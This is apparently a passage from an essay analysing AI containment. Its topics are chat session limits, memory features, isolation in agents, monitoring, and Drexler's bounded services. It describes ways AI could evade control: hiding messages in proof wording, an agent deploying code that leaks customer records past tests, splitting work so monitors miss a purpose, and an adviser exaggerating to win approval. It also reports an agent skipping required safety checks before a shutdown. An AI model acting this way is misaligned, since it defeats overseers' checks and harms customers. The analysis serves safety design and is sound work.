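Microsoft tried a strict limit on session length in February 2023, soon after it opened a chat version of its Bing search engine to testers. The chats had no length limit at first, and a few lasted two hours. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to those testers, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The company suspected that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

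Microsoft then capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context. Microsoft expected few people to mind, because the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages.

Many users did mind. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Five days after its previous announcement, Microsoft wrote that users wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively, and it began raising the cap:

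| When | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023, first cap | 5 | 50 |
| February 2023, first increase | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March 2023 | 10 | 120 |
| Later increase | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June 2023 | 30 | 300 |

The March figures come from a Microsoft executive, who credited steady engineering progress, according to Digital Trends. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* adds that the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, and that Microsoft added a system of tags to help it tell these apart.

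By June, the session limit was twice the length at which the trouble had first appeared. Microsoft had shortened sessions as a temporary fix, and it lengthened them again as it found more specific fixes. The cap was also more disruptive than it would seem from the average chat, because it mostly affected Bing's heaviest users, who were also the most likely to complain.

Microsoft was also loosening the separation between sessions. Three months after the launch, it said that access to past chats was one of the two features users had requested most, and announced that people would soon be able to return to old conversations. It was also considering carrying context from one chat into the next. According to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*, the June increase let users reopen and continue chats that had reached the old limit.

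### The demand for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt to measure what AI loses by forgetting. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, using a theory based on a century of research into human intelligence tests, and gives each 10% of the total score.

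Long-term memory storage is one of the ten. The tests check whether an AI can learn something and recall it later. For example, a user might ask for the name of someone the AI met yesterday, a summary of the ending of a novel draft they discussed the day before, or an exact address from earlier in the day. The score gives 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of events and 3 for remembering things word for word.

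Hendrycks and colleagues scored both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 0 out of 10 for long-term memory, even though the total score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 and the mathematics score rose from 4 out of 10 to the full 10. They describe this lack of memory as a kind of amnesia that forces the AI to learn the context again in every interaction. On their scale, an AI without long-term memory can score at most 90% and never counts as AGI.

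This score measures a difference from people, not a loss of income. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, and they don't claim to predict how much work an AI can automate. They regard long context windows and searches through stored documents as workarounds that hide the missing ability. These workarounds are expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect long windows to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Agents with good notes have still done a lot of useful work across sessions, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a system can't carry anything forward.

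Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights in response to experience. One of the main assumptions behind resetting an agent is that every session starts from the same weights, and such a module would make that false. A developer could still delete the module, but would find it much harder to check what the agent had learned than to read notes the agent had written.

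Companies have been selling simpler forms of memory. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) compares chatbots without memory to brilliant interns who forget everything when a meeting ends. Anthropic's release notes show how quickly one company moved away from separate sessions:

- August 2025: Claude can search a user's past chats on some paid plans.
- September and October 2025: memory of earlier chats reaches business customers, then individual subscribers.
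- November 2025: most chats no longer have a maximum length, because the harness compacts long ones.
- March 2026: free users get memory.
- July 2026: Claude begins updating its memory during conversations, which replaces a daily summary.
- August 2026: the chat product and Cowork begin sharing memories.

Competition was part of the reason memory limits were loosened. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) notes that ChatGPT already offered memory on its free plan, and that Anthropic made it easy for new customers to import their histories from rival chatbots. A company that limited its chatbot's memory for safety would have made customers repeat themselves when a competitor didn't. Bostrom warns that an AI with too little memory is useless. A milder form of this problem applies in business, where a memory limit can make an AI less useful than its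 competitors.

By August 2026 memory was on by default for free and individual paid accounts, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. Some separation remains. Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health or religion unless the user turns on a setting. Users can edit or delete what it has stored, or open an incognito chat, which stays out of memory. Anthropic also keeps a separate memory for each project, which it says prevents confidential discussions from mixing with other work. These measures mainly protect privacy, and an instruction planted in a project could still last as long as that project's memory.

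Two of Microsoft's early experiences with its Azure agent show that memory can cause problems even without an attacker. In one, the agent found a customer's password during an investigation and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The note was sensible, but the password was now somewhere nobody would think to clear when changing passwords. In the other, the agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. A logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because it remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, which is the kind of mistake DeChant warned about.

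### Agents with no walls between tasks

Some agents lack one of these limits from the start. Pirch and colleagues compared four open-source agents with ordinary operating systems and found no deliberate isolation between tasks in any of them. The agents were OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the minimal Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs an existing agent inside a protective layer.

An operating system gives each running program its own memory, and programs can exchange information only through explicit channels such as files. In the four agents, every tool puts its results into the same context window, where they can influence the next tool the agent uses. Some separation happens by accident when an agent compacts its context, but none of the agents has a policy for it.

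All four still had at least partial sandboxing, and NemoClaw had full sandboxing and network filtering. These barriers separate the agent from the computer and the internet, not one task from another. Pirch and colleagues left out hosted programming assistants, which they consider more tightly controlled.

Pirch and colleagues use the example of a request to record next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. With a shared context, the weather service's entire reply, including any instruction someone has hidden in it, stays in view while the agent writes the file. They propose giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels in and out. The spreadsheet step might then receive only seven dates and seven temperatures.

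The same proposal would be harder to apply to a vaguer request. If the user asks the agent to look through a month of email and deal with anything urgent, nobody knows in advance which details one step should pass to the next. A shared context avoids that problem, which may be why developers have kept it. Pirch and colleagues say these agents were adopted quickly because they are convenient and have a low setup cost. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and within about six months was the sixth most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, ranked by user stars. By then it also had more than 100 publicly catalogued security flaws.

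### What isolation hides from overseers

Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install software on their computers that looks for signs of an intrusion. When they evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't see what Claude was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the security software, which could see Cowork only as a single closed program.

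To compensate, Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A log may help a company find out how an agent damaged a folder, but it won't stop the damage as it happens. Companies that have to show regulators or customers that they monitor every computer may therefore prefer a weaker boundary that lets them see what the agent is doing. Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine partly because they were harder to audit there.

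The conflict is less severe at the boundary. If an agent can reach other systems only through a few channels, monitors can inspect everything that passes through those channels. Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork through programs that can examine results before they reach the model. Such a monitor would detect a file leaving the virtual machine but might miss the hours of work that produced it.

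Dividing a task among isolated sessions can also hide a harmful purpose from the model, which is shown only a fragment in each session. A monitor that checks one session at a time has the same problem, so someone has to keep records from all the sessions and read them together.

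## Can bounded AI services remove the tension between usefulness and containment?

Bounded AI services can remove the tension between usefulness and containment for tasks where no action the service is allowed to take could cause the harm people fear. Proving a theorem comes close to meeting this condition. Running live servers doesn't, because the same actions that make the agent useful could also cause the harm.

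The most detailed case for services is in the 2019 report where Drexler also argued that collusion is fragile. Many writers had assumed that very capable AI would be a single agent with general abilities and plans of its own. Drexler instead described a growing collection of services that each perform some kind of task. One of those tasks is developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. His argument rests on three premises:

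1. Valuable work divides into tasks that are limited in scope and duration.
2. A system can do each task with limited resources and information.
3. The systems don't have to add up to an agent with aims of its own.

If all of these hold, people could have the benefits of a general agent without having one to contain.

### Dividing valuable work

Drexler claims that essentially all practical tasks are bounded or could be. His most ambitious example is curing cancer. Other researchers had worried that an AI with this goal might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, modelling cells, allocating money, reviewing rival proposals and treating patients. The law already requires people to supervise some of this work, and he therefore sees human oversight as part of the job.

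Limiting a task's scope and duration gives a system less reason to make plans that reach beyond the task, but the task itself can still be dangerous. Missile guidance, for example, takes only minutes, and Drexler himself names it as a task where speed will favour giving AI direct control.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives economic reasons to doubt that people will keep work divided in this way. It criticizes the idea of "tool AI", which comes from the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky. A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, who decides whether to carry it out, much as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern objects that people want to get to their destination rather than be given directions.

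A person who has to approve each step also slows the process down. If that person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, speeding up all the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose the maintenance agent takes 10 minutes to prepare an update and a reviewer takes another 10 to approve it, so removing the reviewer would double the speed. If a better model then prepares updates in one minute and the review still takes 10, the process takes 11 minutes with the reviewer and one minute without. By keeping the reviewer, the company now gives up an 11-fold speedup instead of a twofold one.

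People may also stop contributing anything useful when they work with AI. Gwern describes chess games in which people and programs played as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

Drexler partly agrees. He expects competition to push people into handing over fast, tactical decisions, such as those in financial trading. He argues that strategic decisions are different because people have time to think and mistakes are more serious. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders who want to keep their power will prefer to choose among them. In a 2018 talk, he gave the example of a commander who asks for several plans, each with a different balance of military effect, civilian deaths and international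 opinion.

This reply is more convincing for a commander who has a week to choose between plans than for a programmer reviewing the two-hundredth request of the day. Claude Code users, for example, had come to approve nearly every request. Much of an agent's work consists of small decisions like these, and a long series of them can matter as much as one strategic choice.

### Limited information and resources

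Drexler argues that developers can limit what a system can do even if they don't understand how it works. They can withhold information from it, as in his 2015 design. A service can't pass on information it lacks, however cleverly it encodes its messages.

He adds that training for a narrow task should itself remove unwanted abilities. If developers penalise a system for the computation it uses, training should strip out whatever doesn't help with the task, much as a racing car's designers leave out whatever would slow it down. The resulting components would have no spare computation for planning world domination.

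A bounded service can have broad knowledge. Drexler's 2015 design began with a nearly empty learner, but by 2019 he thought some services should have extensive knowledge. A translation system, for example, works better with knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives. It still only takes in text and returns text, and it can do this very well without planning anything else. Drexler's later argument fits language models much better than his earlier one.

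However, companies haven't trained their models to be narrow specialists. Even the small model that solved the Towers of Hanoi had many abilities that the puzzle didn't need. Training one general model for thousands of tasks is cheaper than training a new model for each. Drexler has since acknowledged that language models make general agents easier to build than he had expected. The limits on today's services therefore come mostly from their interfaces, and the models behind those interfaces still have abilities the services don't need.

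*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also argues that restricting action makes a system less intelligent. A system learns faster if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each question and which databases to consult. An experiment that adjusts its sampling as results come in can be at least 50% more efficient than one that divides its samples evenly. Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

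Many of the choices in Gwern's examples never affect anything outside the computer. A model can choose which part of a document to concentrate on without access to a command line. Developers can also let a system choose its own training examples and then release a fixed version that can't. Gwern's argument is strongest for knowledge that can only be gained by intervening in the world, such as the results of a medical trial.

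The trivial proof also compares performance without counting harm. Suppose a tool produces $100 of value per task and an agent produces $110, but the agent has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is $50, so the agent's expected value is $60. A company that bears the loss should prefer the tool, but if somebody else bears it, the company still has a $10 incentive to use the agent.

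### Too weak to matter, or too strong to be safe?

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published imaginary conversations with other researchers, including an "imaginary Eric" who defends services. Soares warned that he was probably misunderstanding their proposals in important ways. He argued that if a system is divided into services, either the services will lack whatever makes intelligence powerful and so be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to have "a whole alignment problem" inside it. Alignment here means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend.

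In his report, Drexler expects AI services to become far more capable than people, and he thinks a capable service is safe if its goal ends with the task. He relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent system could have the sole goal of translating one sentence. Bostrom and others expect intelligent agents to seek resources and protect themselves because this would help with nearly any goal that concerns the future, but it wouldn't help a translation system whose goal is finished in a second.

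Soares would probably reply that even if such a system is possible, training may not produce it. He expects AI abilities to improve suddenly at some point, and he doubts that a system would then keep the goals developers had trained into it. He thinks nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably pursue even a simple goal such as producing diamonds, and developers would face the same problem in instilling a bounded goal.

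So the disagreement is about whether training on bounded tasks reliably produces systems with bounded aims. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that it does, because each attacking agent had only one test to pass, in a run that would end. Drexler's own report describes how this can happen, citing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that an AI with the narrow goal of playing the best possible chess could decide to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler's remedy is to penalise a system during training for using resources and for side effects, but this would also have to work for side effects that nobody thought to measure.

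Even if each service has bounded aims, the collection might behave like an agent, though Drexler considers this far from inevitable. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several rational agents into one set, and a customer who distrusts one service can consult its competitor, which wouldn't be possible if they were all one agent. He compares the collection to an economy, which tends to accumulate resources although nobody would say it has a will. But he writes that harmful agent-like behaviour could emerge by accident and "must be a real concern".

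People could create an agent by following a service's advice. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool AI asked for the best plan to achieve a goal. The plan should make good use of its owner's resources, and the AI is one of the most powerful of these, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. The tool doesn't need to want anything to recommend this, because the recommendation is an accurate answer to the question.

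Soares also objected that services would come too late, because undivided systems would improve so quickly that they would end the world before people using services could prevent it. Drexler expects services to come first, because an AI has to be good at AI research before it can improve itself, and people could use that ability to build services. They could then have some services design attacks while others design defences, and put strong defences in place before any hostile agent appeared. This plan requires services to come first and people to use the time well.

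### What Drexler concedes

Drexler writes in one heading that the advantages of services "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling general agents. Anyone with services that can build very capable AI could presumably use them to build a general agent, and he thinks somebody will unless others prevent it. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects most of the world's AI capability to be outside any particular box, so confining one system would leave many others unconfined.

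Companies have commercial reasons to cross that unclear line. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them. It adds that training a system to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, even if its developers would prefer a docile tool.

Drexler's 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, puts more emphasis on how to organise the services. It divides a large project into four roles:

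- AI models compete to propose plans and criticise each other's proposals.
- People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.
- Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Other AI systems monitor progress and report to people, who can revise the plan.

Human organisations already work roughly like this, and accomplish things no individual could. The arrangement includes agents, but no single agent both makes the plan and decides to carry it out. Drexler now says that guaranteeing the good behaviour of a single superintelligent AI is unnecessary, and that it wouldn't be enough, because careless or malicious people could still build a dangerous one.

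People choosing a plan depend on honest advice, and a badly designed AI adviser would have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a plan would be worth $100 if the client followed it, and the client has a 50% chance of accepting an honest description but an 80% chance of accepting an exaggerated one. If developers reward the adviser for the results it brings about, it earns an average of $50 by being honest and $80 by exaggerating. Drexler suggests rewarding it instead for how good the results would be if the client accepted the plan. The adviser then earns $100 with either description, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. He warns that competition may still favour advisers whose messages are appealing rather than true.

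### An AI that explains but doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues go further and propose removing agency from the system altogether. Their "Scientist AI" is designed to explain the world rather than act in it. Its two main parts are a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly, so the system can give a probability instead of a confident guess.

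A Scientist AI could hold an enormous amount of knowledge about the world, so the design doesn't depend on a short memory. It is supposed to have no lasting goals and no built-in awareness of its own situation, and it could act only by answering questions. Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent chooses its answers to earn a reward from its operator. A Scientist AI would instead aim to report whatever probability the evidence supports, which should give it less reason to please or mislead anyone.

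Someone could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent with a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries out that action. Keeping it non-agentic therefore depends on the people and software around it as well as on its design.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for other agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, and the harness would block the action if that chance was too high. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each carry a risk just below it, about 10 of them will cause harm on average.

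### When is the tension absent?

These arguments suggest that a task is free of the tension between usefulness and containment only if no permitted sequence of the actions it needs can cause the harm people fear. This test applies whether the system counts as a tool or an agent.

Applying the test involves naming a particular harm, listing the fewest actions the task requires, and considering every sequence of those actions. Unlikely sequences count because a model searching for a way around its limits may choose one. The test also covers the effects of the output on whoever uses it. For example, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, doesn't steer any cars but can make traffic in an area much worse because so many drivers follow its routes.

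A company writes a theorem in a formal language and asks a model to prove it, and a small conventional program checks every line of the proof. If the company is afraid of coming to believe something false, the task passes the test, provided that the checker works. A million bad proofs would only waste computing time. The model's aims don't matter, and a more capable model is more useful because it proves more theorems.

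The same task can fail the test for other harms. The company may have written down the wrong theorem, or the proof may reveal how to break a cipher. The proof can also carry a hidden message. If the model has two equally good ways to write each of 100 steps, its choices can convey 100 bits. If the company only needs to know that the theorem is true, it can close this channel by keeping the proof sealed and releasing only the checker's verdict.

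Translation, Drexler's favourite example, passes the test for some harms. A system that only turns text into text can't delete a file or transfer money. But if it translates a medicine leaflet, one misplaced decimal point could lead a patient to take ten times the right dose, and the system can't translate the leaflet without being able to write numbers.

For the leaflet, safety depends on the translator being accurate and having no reason to deceive. Session isolation, a short memory and a narrow interface can't ensure either. The company could have a different model translate the leaflet back and compare the result with the original, which would catch many mistakes. A restaurant could accept the remaining risk for its menu, since customers can usually send back the wrong dish.

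**Software maintenance with the right to deploy.** The maintenance agent could previously only propose changes, but if the company gets tired of approving them, it might let the agent deploy them to the live servers itself. The agent could then write a change that copies customer records to an outside address, make sure it passes the software's tests, and deploy it. Every step is permitted, so the task fails the test. No limit on the agent's memory would prevent this, because the agent could easily do it all in one session.

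The company could deploy each change to 1% of its 100,000 customers first and reverse it if something goes wrong. This would limit a crash to about 1,000 people, but the company can't take back records that have already leaked. It also wouldn't help much if the change behaved well until it reached everyone.

Drexler's four roles limit what each part can do. The model that writes a change can't deploy it, and the agent that deploys it can't alter the code, so neither could leak the records alone. However, the system as a whole still puts new code on live servers, so it fails the test just as the single agent did. Whether a bad change gets through depends on the person who chooses and on the critics, which shouldn't be copies of the model that wrote the code.

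### Does greater capability change the answer?

A task that passes the test still passes when the model becomes more capable, because the test covers every permitted sequence of actions, including those that only a very capable system would find. The refund agent's maximum loss, for example, doesn't rise when the model improves. If a task seemed safe with a weak model but proves dangerous with a strong one, it never passed the test. Either people had ruled out only the sequences they could think of, or the weak model hadn't been capable enough to find the dangerous ones.

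This is likely to happen most often with text that people read. A few paragraphs from a weak model are unlikely to talk an engineer into granting access to a server. But paragraphs that would succeed may exist, and a stronger model is more likely to find them. As models improve, fewer of the same tasks could therefore seem safe.

Greater capability can also reduce the actions a task needs. Suppose a model could repair the invoicing program and formally prove that the new code never reads customer records. The company could then require a proof check before code reaches its live servers, and let the agent deploy anything that passes. The agent would no longer need the power to deploy code that could leak those records. The idea is plausible, since Drexler notes that some practical operating systems already have mathematically provable security guarantees. People still have to specify the property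 they want, though, and a proof about customer records doesn't show that the invoices are correct.

A company can say precisely which records a program must not read, but not what makes a web shop pleasant to use or a contract fair. If a model makes routine repairs provably safe, the company may also become more willing to give it larger jobs, such as redesigning the whole shop. The company would then need somebody to judge the result again.
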